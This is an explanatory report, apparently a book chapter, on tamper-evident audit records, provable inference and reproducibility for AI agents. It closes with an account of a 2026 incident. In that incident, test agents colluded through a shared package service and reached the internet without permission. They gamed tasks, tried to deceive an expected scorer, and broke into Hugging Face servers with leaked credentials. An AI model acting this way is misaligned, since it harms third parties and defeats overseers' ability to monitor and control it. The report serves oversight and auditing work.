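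When the recorder is down, a short delay in processing invoices is usually a lesser problem than a gap in the record. An agent that monitors hospital patients for signs of danger should probably keep working and save its entries locally until the recorder is working again. Those entries need a label, because the agent may have been able to change them while they were stored locally.

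## Detecting changes to the record

A recorder outside the model's control stops the agent from writing its own log, but whoever administers the disk can still change the entries. An engineer who deployed a faulty version, or a manager who expects a lawsuit, may have a reason to change an entry and the password to do it. A tamper-evident record lets a reviewer detect the change afterwards, even if an administrator made it. Such records rely on two cryptographic tools, hashes and digital signatures.

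### Hashes and digital signatures

The fingerprints of invoice files described earlier are hashes, fixed-length codes that a hash function computes from any data. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 32 bytes, usually written as 64 letters and digits. Anyone can run it, and the same data always gives the same hash, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Some files must share a hash because there are more possible files than hashes, but with about 10⁷⁷ possible hashes, nobody has a practical way to find two such files.

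A hash shows whether data has changed but not who produced it, so the recorder can also add a digital signature. The recorder signs the text with a private key, which it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signature with the linked public key. The check fails if the text differs by even one character from what the recorder signed. A valid signature shows only that someone with the private key signed the text.

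### The hash chain

If each entry had its own separate hash, someone could change an entry, compute its new hash and leave no trace. A hash chain makes this harder because each hash also covers the one before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), e(i))

Here e(i) is entry number i, h(i) is its hash and H is the hash function. The first entry has no predecessor, so it uses a fixed starting value, such as the word "GENESIS" in the Python library that Ojewale and colleagues built.

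SHA-256 is too long to work through by hand, so this example uses a toy hash function. It multiplies the previous hash by 31, adds the payment amount, and takes the remainder after dividing by 997. For the first entry, the previous hash is set to 0. Suppose the agent swaps two digits and pays €4,150 on an invoice for €1,450, and an employee later edits the second entry to hide the mistake.

| Entry | Amount recorded | Original hash | Amount after the edit | Recomputed hash |
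|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €18,200 | 254 | €18,200 | 254 |
| 2 | €4,150 | 60 | €1,450 | 351 |
| 3 | €9,600 | 493 | €9,600 | 541 |

If the employee changes only the amount, a reviewer who recomputes the chain gets 351 for entry 2 but finds 60 in the file. If the employee also replaces the 60 with 351, the mismatch moves to entry 3, where the reviewer gets 541 but finds 493. A mismatch shows that someone changed the record at or before that entry, but it doesn't reveal the original amount, so the company still needs a second copy of the entries.

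The toy function would be useless in practice, because adding €997 to any payment leaves its hash unchanged. An employee could replace €4,150 with €5,147, and the hash would still be 60. With SHA-256, finding such a substitute is not feasible.

#### Two changes the chain does not reveal

The employee could also replace the 493 with 541. All three hashes would then match their entries, and the reviewer would find nothing wrong. The hashing method is public and needs no secret, so anyone who can write to the file can rebuild the chain from the edited entry onwards. An ordinary laptop can do this for a million entries in under a minute. Only someone who had kept the original final hash, 493, outside the file would notice the change.

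Removing entries from the end is even easier. If the employee deletes entry 3, the first two entries still form a valid chain that ends at 60. Replaying the chain alone cannot reveal a missing end, so Ojewale and colleagues go too far when they write that an auditor can replay it to confirm that nobody has altered or truncated the trail. Their paper also mentions strengthening the file with outside timestamps, which does help.

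The reviewer needs a checkpoint, which is a signed note of how many entries the chain had at a given time and what its last hash was. *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026) sets out how to use one. The chain may have grown since the checkpoint, as long as the noted hash still appears at its old position. Any other difference is a conflict, but the reviewer should not assume that someone deleted entries, since the signer may have made a mistake or signed two different histories. The reviewer also has to confirm who signed the checkpoint, because otherwise anyone could forge one and accuse the company of deleting records. If the company supplies both the chain and the checkpoint, it can shorten the chain and leave out the checkpoint that would show this.

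#### Keys that change with every entry

Schneier and Kelsey (1999) addressed the rebuilding problem in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*. They assumed that an intruder would eventually take over the machine that keeps the log. In their scheme, the machine uses a secret key to compute an authentication code for each entry. It then derives the next key from the current one with a function that nobody can reverse, and erases the old key. An intruder who takes over the machine at noon finds only the current key, so they cannot compute valid codes for altered versions of the morning's entries.

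Whoever checks these codes needs the starting secret, and anyone with that secret can also forge entries. Yavuz, Ning and Reiter point out that the public cannot verify such logs, which rules them out for uses like public financial auditing. Digital signatures remove this problem but require more computation. The code-based scheme also gives outsiders little protection against the company, because the company could have kept the early keys.

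### Merkle trees

A hash chain is slow to check. To prove that one entry from January belongs to a chain of a million entries, the company has to supply every later link up to a final hash that the reviewer trusts.

A Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter. transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* explains it with four records. Software hashes each record, hashes the four results in pairs, and then hashes the two new results together. This final hash is the root, and changing any record changes it.

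To prove that the third record is in the tree, the company supplies the record and two hashes, the hash of the fourth record and the combined hash of the first two. The reviewer hashes the third record, combines the result with the fourth record's hash, combines that with the hash for the first two, and checks that the final hash matches the known root. The reviewer never sees the other records.

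Each additional hash in the proof doubles the number of entries the tree can hold, so twenty hashes are enough for 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, entries. At 32 bytes per hash, that proof takes 640 bytes. The invoice company could prove to one supplier that its payment is in the log without revealing anything about the other suppliers.

A consistency proof shows that the company has only added to the log since an earlier date. Suppose an auditor kept yesterday's root, which covered four entries, and the log now has eight. Today's root should be the hash of yesterday's root combined with one hash for the four new entries. The company supplies that hash, and the auditor does the calculation with yesterday's root. If anyone has changed an old entry, the result will not match today's root. When the log sizes are not such round numbers, the proof needs more hashes, but only about 20 for a million entries.

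*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) describes a log built around proofs like these. Nobody has to trust the computer that keeps the log, because auditors repeatedly request proof that particular entries are still there and that the log is consistent with what they saw before. In benchmarks, it handled more than 1,750 events and 8,000 audits a second on the hardware of the time. The log gives no protection if nobody requests the proofs.

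The largest use of the idea so far is on the web. In 2011 intruders at DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued the certificates browsers use to recognize genuine websites, created hundreds of false ones, including one for Google. Google engineers responded with Certificate Transparency, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the main body for internet standards, published in 2013. Companies that issue certificates now enter them in public logs built on Merkle trees, and browsers such as Chrome reject certificates that lack evidence of logging. Website owners can find false certificates by checking the logs, but the logs do not prevent anyone from issuing them.

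### Agent Flight Recorder

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, September 2026) applies these methods to AI agents. Its prototype, about 1,500 lines of Python, intercepts each tool call and writes an entry much like the invoice record, including the proposed action, the policy checks and the result. It also records the exact versions of the agent's software and tools, and any delegation from other agents.

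The researchers leave out reasoning text, partly because providers may forbid customers to log it. A company that wants to keep this text as testimony would have to store it separately.

The recorder first writes each entry in a standard form with a fixed order of fields. This is necessary because two programs might save the same facts in a different order, which would change the hash and raise a false alarm. It then links the entries in a hash chain and builds a Merkle tree for every 100 of them, a batch the researchers call an epoch. Each epoch also gets a hash of its own:

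R(t) = H(M(t), R(t−1))

M(t) is the root of the Merkle tree for epoch t, and R(t−1) is the hash of the previous epoch, so nobody can drop a whole epoch unnoticed. The recorder publishes each R(t) on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together and that is hard to rewrite. This is called anchoring. The company keeps the contents of the entries, encrypted under a separate key for each entry, so it can open three of 100 entries for an auditor without opening the rest.

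The researchers tampered with a log of 10,000 made-up events at ten positions and recorded how often the software noticed.

| Change | Hash chain only | With Merkle trees | With anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleted entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Entries in a different order | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| A second, conflicting history | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain missed changes to the last entry because, in this design, an entry's hash is stored only in the entry that follows it. There were no false alarms.

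These attacks were simple. The simulated intruder evidently did not recompute the later hashes, since a chain rebuilt that way would have passed every time. The attack in the bottom row is closer to what a dishonest administrator would do. Each of the two histories was valid by itself, so the software could identify the false one only by comparing it with the hashes already on the blockchain. The 100% result there is expected mathematically, so the test mainly confirms that the code works.

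#### Overhead

The full system took about 48 microseconds and stored 512 bytes per event. Ordinary logging took 20 microseconds and stored 272 bytes, so the protection and the richer entries together added about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes. One event in a hundred took about 30 milliseconds, because the recorder then had to close an epoch and sign its hash. In a replay of 38 events from real coding agents, the delay was even smaller.

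If the invoice company records 11 entries for each of 10,000 payments, it has 110,000 entries. The extra processing would take about three seconds, plus about half a minute to sign 1,100 epochs, and the extra storage would be 26 megabytes. Scanned invoices and copies of review screens would take far more space.

The researchers measured the work involved in anchoring on a test network and estimated that anchoring 100,000 events would cost $6,885 on the main Ethereum network but $2.30 on a network built on top of it. These figures assume particular fees, which vary a good deal. Smaller epochs cost more but leave less time for tampering. At one event a second, an epoch of 10 events leaves the newest entries unprotected for up to 10 seconds, and an epoch of 1,000 for up to about 17 minutes.

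The paper also reports that a text search of the ordinary log for one particular policy check returned 79 matches, of which one was right. A search of the new recorder's fields returned only the right one. This improvement comes from storing facts in labeled fields, which a company could do without cryptography.

#### Limits

Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge several limits of the recorder. An action that bypasses it leaves no entry, and its hashes do not reveal the omission. If an intruder takes over the machine, entries written afterwards may be false. If the company loses the stored contents, the published hash still proves that a log existed, but nobody can recover what was in it. An operator can also delay anchoring until it has edited the entries, unless someone outside watches for late anchors.

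The evaluation was also limited. All the activity except the 38 coding events was artificial. The researchers wrote both the incidents and the questions, so no independent investigator has yet tried to use the recorder to explain a real failure.

### Where to publish the root

An anchor protects the record only if the company cannot change it later. A blockchain is one option among several.

| Where the root goes | What a reviewer has to trust | Main weakness |
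|---|---|---|
| An email to the company's accountant or bank | That the recipient kept it and is independent | A stranger may not accept the recipient as neutral |
| A timestamping authority, which signs the hash together with the time | The authority's key and clock | The company can timestamp two histories and show only one |
| A transparency log, a public log with Merkle proofs | The log's operator, and the people who monitor it | The operator can show different logs to different people if nobody compares them |
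| A public blockchain | That the network keeps running and does not rewrite its past | Fees, and the need to know which account belongs to the company |

Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that only a blockchain lets any third party check the record when the two sides of a dispute never agreed on whom to trust. They accept that a hash chain with write-once storage is enough for internal audits, and that a transparency log or timestamp may be cheaper and simpler if the parties have already chosen an auditor. They tested none of these alternatives.

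Using a blockchain still requires prior arrangements, which weakens the case for it. The other side has to know which blockchain account is the company's real one, and it needs the entries, which the company holds. A dishonest company could anchor a second history from another account, much as it could buy a second timestamp. Timestamps also have legal standing in some places, such as the EU, where courts presume that the date on a qualified timestamp, one from a supervised provider, is accurate.

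The invoice company and its bank already have a contract, so they could name a timestamping authority or a transparency log in it. A blockchain makes more sense for agents that deal with strangers, because the parties have no contract and may find it hard to agree on a neutral intermediary after something has gone wrong.

### The state of the IETF's work

Certificate Transparency covers only website certificates. The IETF's working group on Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT) has extended the approach to signed statements of any kind. Its main standard is *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, June 2026). An issuer signs a statement and sends it to a transparency service. The service checks that the statement meets its registration policy, adds it to a log, and returns a receipt, which is a signed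 proof that the statement is in the log. The standard is mainly about software supply chains, but the service does not need to interpret a statement's contents, so the invoice company could register its daily root.

A companion specification, *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT) Reference APIs* (Birkholz, Geater and Delignat-Lavaud, 2026), describes how programs communicate with such a service. According to its document page, the IETF had approved it by August 2026 and it was waiting for an editor. Checking a receipt requires the service's public key, and services replace their keys from time to time, which creates a problem for records that a company keeps for years. Under the specification, services should therefore keep old public keys available for as long as anyone may need to verify a receipt, and holders of receipts should keep the keys too.

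The work on AI agents is much less settled. Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, and the drafts that apply SCITT to agents come from individuals, without the group's endorsement. Besides Toraman's, they include *An Agent Action Capsule Profile for SCITT* (Mih, 2026), last updated on November 24, and *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026), whose April version was due to expire in October. Emirdag proposes that the agent's operator sign each record and an independent custodian run the log, which is a sensible division of duties. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) combines SCITT with remote attestation, in which hardware provides evidence about the software that produced a record.

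Because several drafts overlap, a company cannot yet pick a format and expect other companies' tools to read it. Even Toraman's own software does not yet produce all the fields that a SCITT service requires, so a service could refuse its receipts. The general SCITT standard is a safer choice for now.

### What the mathematics proves

If an entry matches a root that the company published in March, the entry has not changed since March, as long as the hash function is sound and the company could not alter the published root. The check does not depend on the honesty of any administrator.

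The chain does not show that the entry was true in March. If the harness mistook a timeout for a clean reply and wrote "no match", the chain will preserve that error. Kelsey made the same point about the earlier scheme in a message quoted in *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006), warning that such logs only work "if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written". According to the SCITT standard, registering a statement likewise proves only that the issuer produced it.

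It also does not show that the record is complete, because an entry that nobody wrote has no hash. Issuers can also register some statements and withhold others. Checking coverage still requires the separate tests described earlier.

The times in the entries can also be wrong. The recorder's clock could be off, or a dishonest operator could have it write a false time before it computes the hash. An outside timestamp proves that an entry existed by a certain moment, but the entry could be older. To show that an entry is no older than a certain moment, the recorder can include something in it that nobody could have known earlier, such as a random number the auditor sent that morning.

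A signed receipt for an agent's action does not prove that a named person authorized that exact action beforehand, that another system later reported success, or that the intended effect happened. Toraman's draft separates these three claims, which people tend to conflate when they see such a receipt.

The Horizon case shows why these limits matter. If Horizon had linked its transactions in a hash chain, the chain would have protected every transaction from later changes, including those that Fujitsu staff inserted remotely, and prosecutors could have presented the record as mathematically verified.

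### When ordinary logs are enough

Many engineers would say that a company needs none of this, and that a log only a few people can edit is enough for most uses. They are probably right if "most uses" means most of the times someone opens a log. People mostly read logs to find faults, and an engineer who wants to know why a search timed out has no reason to suspect a forgery. Missing entries and vague fields probably ruin more investigations than tampering does, although nobody has good figures on either.

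Write-once storage strengthens the case for ordinary logs because it prevents edits and deletions that a hash would only detect. But it works only if someone has configured it properly and the provider runs it correctly. Crosby and Wallach made this criticism of the write-only devices on sale in 2009. Outsiders also have to trust the provider, whereas anyone with the entries and a published root hash can recompute the root and compare the two.

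Access controls are weakest when the people with access are under suspicion. A company whose agent has paid a sanctioned supplier has a motive to change its log, and a regulator can't tell from access controls alone whether it did. The agent may also have access it should not have, so a list of authorized editors may not include everything that can edit the log.

Hashing adds little overhead in systems like Agent Flight Recorder, so overhead is a poor reason to leave it out. A better reason is the work of running the system, since someone has to look after the keys, recompute the chain regularly, and investigate mismatches, some of which will turn out to come from software updates. A company that will not do this work gains little from a hash chain.

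An ordinary log with restricted access is enough for an assistant that drafts internal memos. But the company may have to convince a bank or a court that the invoice agent's record is unaltered, so that record needs an anchor outside the company. The simplest version is a program that computes a 64-character root hash every evening and emails it to the company's outside accountant. An administrator could still rewrite that day's entries before the email goes out, but if anyone changed them afterward, their root hash would no longer match the one in the accountant's inbox.

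## Reconstructing and rerunning a decision

Suppose the invoice company learns in December that its agent paid a sanctioned subsidiary in March. The record shows that the agent searched only for the parent company, and the root hash in the accountant's inbox shows that nobody has edited the record since. An auditor may also want to know whether the agent would make the same mistake again, or whether the model named in the record wrote that search, but the record alone can't establish either.

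### Four levels of reconstruction

| Level | What the company must have saved | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Complete, linked entries with times, versions and approvals | What happened, in what order, and on whose authority? |
| Replay | Every model reply and tool reply exactly as it arrived, plus the harness and its rules as they stood that day | Did the ordinary software respond correctly to those replies? |
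| Rerun | The exact text the model received, its settings, the tool replies, and access to the same model | Does the model give the same answer again? |
| Verification | A fingerprint of the model published beforehand, and a proof or signed hardware report made for the answer | Did the stated model produce this answer from this input? |

In a replay, the harness runs again but gets the stored replies instead of contacting the model, the screening service or the bank. This costs almost nothing and moves no money. If the stored search reply contains a near match and the replayed harness releases the payment anyway, either the harness has a bug or the company saved the wrong version of it.

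A company can also replay old invoices under a new rule. If the agent requested only names with a score of at least 85, a replay can show what a minimum of 95 would have done. It can't test a minimum of 80, because the screening service never returned the names that scored between 80 and 85.

In a rerun, the reviewer calls the model again with the same text. When the model outputs a search request, the reviewer supplies the stored reply. If the model did not make that request in March, there is no stored reply, so the reviewer has to stop or search an archived copy of the list from the day of the original decision.

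### Why the same prompt can give different answers

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, and software then picks one. The temperature setting controls how random that pick is. At temperature zero the software always takes the most likely token, so a rerun should produce the same text, but on hosted models it often doesn't. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), a paper on randomness in AI agents, explains that fixing the seed of the random number generator removes only the randomness of the pick. The probabilities can also change slightly from run to run.

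They change because of rounding. Computers store these numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits, so the order of addition can affect the result. With three digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, shows that the order of the additions changes mainly because a server processes several customers' requests together in a batch. The server's kernels, the small programs that run on its graphics processor (GPU), divide up the sums differently for batches of different sizes. The answer to one customer's prompt therefore depends on how busy the server was, which the invoice company's record can't show. Many engineers blame the GPU's many cores, which work at once and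 may finish in a different order each time, but the lab's researchers ran the same matrix multiplication on a GPU 1,000 times and got exactly the same result each time.

Most of these differences have no effect. But when two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that token.

Factors other than batching can also change the answer. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) describes tests that sent requests one at a time. The answers could still differ depending on whether the server had reused stored work from an earlier request with the same opening text. The paper also cites a study in which changing only the serving software moved benchmark scores by up to 16.6 points. A different type of GPU can change the result too.

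#### The Thinking Machines experiment

Qwen3-235B, a large open model, gave 80 different answers when it was asked 1,000 times at temperature zero to "Tell me about Richard Feynman." The most common answer appeared only 78 times, so a rerun had less than an 8% chance of matching a given original word for word.

All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Both are true, so the difference would not matter to most readers. An auditor of the invoice agent should likewise ignore differences in wording and compare the searches and the decision to hold or release.

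When the researchers replaced the kernels with "batch-invariant" ones, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 42 seconds with an improved version of these kernels, 62% longer than the 26 seconds they took without them.

*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the team behind SGLang, a popular serving program, later reduced the overhead to about 34%. However, *Same Request, Different Answer* notes that SGLang's tests ran with the cache for repeated text switched off, so they don't measure any overhead from losing it.

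Making one customer's answers repeatable can also slow the server for others. *LLM-42* (2026) found that adding one request for a repeatable answer to ten ordinary ones forced the whole batch onto the slower kernels and cut the server's output by 56%. Its method generates text at normal speed, then checks only the requests that need repeatability and redoes any tokens that differ. *CoRun* (2026) keeps most of the ordinary kernels and pads every batch to the same shape. With a method like *LLM-42*'s, a company could make payment decisions repeatable and skip the extra checks for routine email.

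### What breaks reruns in practice

The model may no longer be available, because providers often retire hosted models within a few years and a lawsuit over a payment can easily take longer. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. That makes a later rerun possible in principle, but doesn't give an auditor the right to one. A company that uses an open model can keep its own copy. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 32 billion parameters needs 64 gigabytes, so storage is rarely a problem. To rerun the model, the company also needs the serving software and a compatible GPU.

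Providers also change which version a model name refers to. In "How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?" (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou found that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% in June. A customer can avoid this by pinning the version, which means requesting a dated release instead of a general name.

Pinning a model version doesn't keep the serving system constant. In August and September 2025, three infrastructure bugs lowered the quality of Claude's answers. In the worst hour, one of them sent 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to misconfigured servers. A customer's log would still have shown the correct model name.

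The data an agent looks up can also change. If the agent searches today's sanctions list during a rerun and holds the payment, the reason may be that the government added the supplier in June, after the original decision. A rerun therefore has to use the search results, web pages and database entries stored during the original run.

Small differences also accumulate over a long job. If each step has a 1% chance of going differently, a job of 50 steps will depart from the original about 39% of the time, and a job of 200 steps about 87% of the time. A reviewer can avoid this by restoring the recorded text before each step and rerunning only that step, so that each result can be compared with the original separately. This works only if the company saved the model's exact input at every step.

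A reviewer who has the model can also check a reply without generating it again. *TOPLOC* (2025) describes a method in which the provider stores a fingerprint of the model's internal activity, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. The reviewer runs the recorded text through the model and compares the fingerprints, allowing for rounding differences. This is faster than the original run because the model processes the whole reply at once instead of one token at a time.

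### Proofs that a stated model gave the answer

An auditor without a copy of the model has to trust the provider. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a provider could save money unnoticed, such as sending some requests to a smaller model or using a more heavily compressed copy. A receipt signed by the provider doesn't help, because the provider is the party under suspicion.

A cryptographic proof of inference avoids this. The provider publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights, called a commitment, which it cannot later change. For each answer, it produces a proof that the committed model computed that output from the given prompt. Checking the proof doesn't require the weights, so anyone can do it even after the provider has retired the model.

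Until recently such proofs were practical only for small models. Three systems from 2026 show how far this has changed. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proves complete answers from two fairly small models. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves answers from mid-sized open models on one GPU. FlashProve, which Anthropic and outside collaborators released on November 2, handles a model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of which are active for each token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives its main figures.

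| System | Model | Proving speed | Time to check a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProve | GPT-2 and Gemma 3 | 174 and 86 tokens a minute | 1 to 3.7 seconds |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds | 19 seconds |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | About 110 tokens a second | 17 seconds |

According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), FlashProve takes about nine seconds to prove 1,000 tokens, while an earlier system called VerInf took 14.3 hours for the same number of tokens from the same model. The improvement is large, but the speeds can't be used to rank the systems because the hardware and the exact claims differ.

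Generating a proof still takes far more computing time than generating the answer. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the answer, and FlashProve uses roughly 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as ordinary serving software. The cost in money can be modest. Solberg puts the cost of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents, so proving one model call of that length for each of 10,000 payments would cost $640 and produce about 1.4 terabytes of proofs.

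#### What the proofs cover

These systems prove the computations of an integer version of the model, because a proof needs exact arithmetic and ordinary floating-point results depend on the order of the additions. The integer version can give different answers from the original. At temperature zero, Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports that, for FlashProve, none of 192 replies from ordinary serving software matched the integer model's top choice at every token. A company that wants strict proofs therefore has to use the integer version to make its decisions.

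FlashProve is also limited to 1,024 tokens of text, which an invoice, a supplier's file and a page of instructions could easily exceed together. Sable handles 16,384, but its proofs leak information, and about 19,000 of them would be enough to reveal a secret model's weights, so it suits open models. Its proofs also cover random sampling, using a seed that depends on a number from the client. That number matters to an auditor because a company that controlled the seed could run the agent ten times and keep the most convenient answer.

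Song's alternative keeps ordinary floating-point serving and proves only randomly chosen pieces of the computation. Under the default settings, a provider could get just under half of the computation wrong and still might not be caught. Lowering that threshold to 10% raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and multiplies the proving work by about 6.6. Full tests so far have used models with at most 4 billion parameters. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) also relies on sampling. Its method takes milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for an older system's full proof of Llama-2-7B, but gives a weaker guarantee.

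#### Hardware attestation

The signed hardware reports described earlier can tie an answer to a model if the reported software includes a fingerprint of the weights and signs each answer. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, a page from the research organization FAR.AI, modern CPUs and some AI chips can already produce such reports. In "Confidential LLM Inference" (2025), Marcin Chrapek and colleagues measured a throughput loss of only 4% to 8% on NVIDIA's H100 in its protected mode.

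The auditor has to trust the chipmaker's keys and the physical security of the machine. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* notes that NVIDIA excludes sophisticated physical attacks from the H100's protection. In October 2025 academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing under $1,000 to read a server's memory traffic and extract the keys used to sign attestation reports. The attack requires physical access, so the weakness is serious when the suspect is the provider that owns the machine. Attestation is more reliable when the concern is an outside intruder or a careless engineer.

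Neither a proof nor an attestation would reveal that the screening service had returned a false "no match".

### Does an auditor need to rerun the decision?

Some people argue that an auditor who can't repeat a decision hasn't tested it. Auditors already value reperformance, and Thinking Machines Lab criticizes the habit of dismissing numerical differences on the grounds that AI systems are random anyway. Others reply that nobody can rerun a human decision either. An auditor who examines a payments clerk's work reads the file, checks the facts and asks whether the clerk followed the rules, and could examine an AI agent's work the same way.

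The second view is right for establishing what happened in March. If the agent searches for the subsidiary when it is rerun in December, the March record is no less accurate, and the company has still paid a sanctioned supplier. A matching rerun adds some support to the record, but the bank's and the screening service's records are better evidence. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* examines which parts of a system have to be repeatable for a given purpose and how much effort that takes, which is more useful than demanding repeatability everywhere. For the invoice agent, the sanctions search and the payment rules should be exactly repeatable, which takes little effort because they are ordinary software.

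People are inconsistent too, but their inconsistency is harder to measure, because a clerk who sees the same invoice twice may remember it, whereas a model can start afresh a hundred times. "Noise" (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, describes an insurance company where executives expected two underwriters pricing the same case to differ by about 10%. The typical difference was 55%, which the file on any one case would not have revealed.

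Suppose the auditor reruns the March invoice 100 times under the original settings, and the agent omits the subsidiary 7 times. The true omission rate for this invoice is probably between 3% and 14%, so the company was somewhat unlucky. A fixed rule that requires a search for every named subsidiary would be a sensible remedy. If the agent omits it all 100 times, the model or the instructions are at fault, and other invoices with subsidiaries probably have the same problem.

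Rerunning a decision can't show whether it is stable if the system always gives the same answer. A model that gives "search" a probability of 50.1% and "skip" 49.9% will choose "search" every time at temperature zero with batch-invariant kernels, so the decision will look stable. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues against deterministic inference partly because variation between runs is informative. An auditor can use a repeatable set-up to check the record, then test stability by allowing random sampling or by making changes that shouldn't matter, such as using a different date format.

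These reruns don't show why the agent made its choice. If it holds an invoice in all 100 reruns, the cause could be the supplier's name, its country or a sentence in the invoice. To tell these apart, the auditor has to change one detail at a time. If the agent still holds the invoice 98 times out of 100 with a different country but only 5 times with a different name, then the name matters and the country hardly does, at least for this invoice and this version of the model. The auditor still won't know how the model used the name, and asking the model would only produce another self-report.

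## Reading the record and acting on it

The company reruns an invoice a hundred times only after someone has noticed a problem with it. The invoice agent writes far more entries than anyone will read, so the company needs a routine for choosing which ones people review.

### Alerts, samples and control tests

Automated alerts can check every entry, but only for faults that somebody foresaw. Software can flag any payment without an earlier search, any release that followed a timeout, and any override that took less than ten seconds. Each alert needs a named person to answer it who has the power to stop the agent. In urgent cases the software can act before that person does. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for models trying to escape a test environment. When it finds one, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task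 and alerts a human.

A large enough random sample can reveal faults that nobody foresaw. At version B's error rate, a reviewer who checks 100 payments has a 43% chance of finding no errors. The reviewer can also choose risky cases to check, such as first payments to foreign suppliers, but should leave them out when estimating the error rate because they aren't typical.

A control test checks whether a safeguard works by giving it something to catch. The company could send the agent an invoice from an invented supplier whose name is spelled slightly differently from one on the sanctions list, payable to an account the company owns. If the agent releases the payment, the company then checks whether an alert goes off and how long it takes someone to respond.

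ETSI, a European standards organization, has turned this kind of routine into an assessment method, which its technical specification TS 104 008 describes as "continuous auditing-based conformity assessment". A conventional assessor checks an AI system once, usually before launch, and the result may be out of date as soon as the model changes. Under TS 104 008, an organization turns each requirement into something it can measure. Software collects the evidence automatically while the system runs, and the assessment consists of repeatedly comparing that evidence with the requirement.

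The company might require the invoice agent to screen every payee before paying. It could measure the share of payments on the bank's list for which the screening service recorded an earlier query, and set a minimum of 99.9%. Software could calculate the share every night and after every change of model. If it fell to 99%, the company would know the next morning instead of at the next annual audit.

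The checks can miss problems because they cover only what someone has set up a measure for. The review screen that left out the suppliers' addresses would pass the checks every night, because the search ran, the hold worked and a person approved the release.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's agents broke into it in July 2026 during ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack.

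OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own environment without direct internet access. Many had tasks that could not be done. The agents were not supposed to be able to communicate, but they shared the package service, Artifactory, and on July 8 an agent stuck on an impossible task used it to leave a request for help. Others found the request and replied. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed.

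*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce correct answers without doing the tasks. They held these answers back because they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained that way. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the answers would have passed. The agents spent days trying to deceive the check they expected, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that check worked.

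On July 10 an agent found Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the internet. By the next afternoon agents were running commands on the company's servers. About 700 agents eventually took part, running code on 41 production servers and downloading four private code repositories before losing access on July 13.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer, to ask whether its data was affected. On July 19, an alert about agents attacking OpenAI's internal systems led its staff to a store of stolen credentials. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them, and it had found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own investigation. The companies made the connection by comparing their records.

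#### The warnings

OpenAI's records had contained signs of trouble for weeks.

| Date | What staff or monitors noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Its report describes no response |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network, and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents using a message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
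| July 4–5 | Agent traffic crashed Artifactory, and responders found that an intruder had administrator control | It took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed the tests on July 7 |
| July 19 | A monitoring tool flagged unusual use of Artifactory's credentials | It began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |

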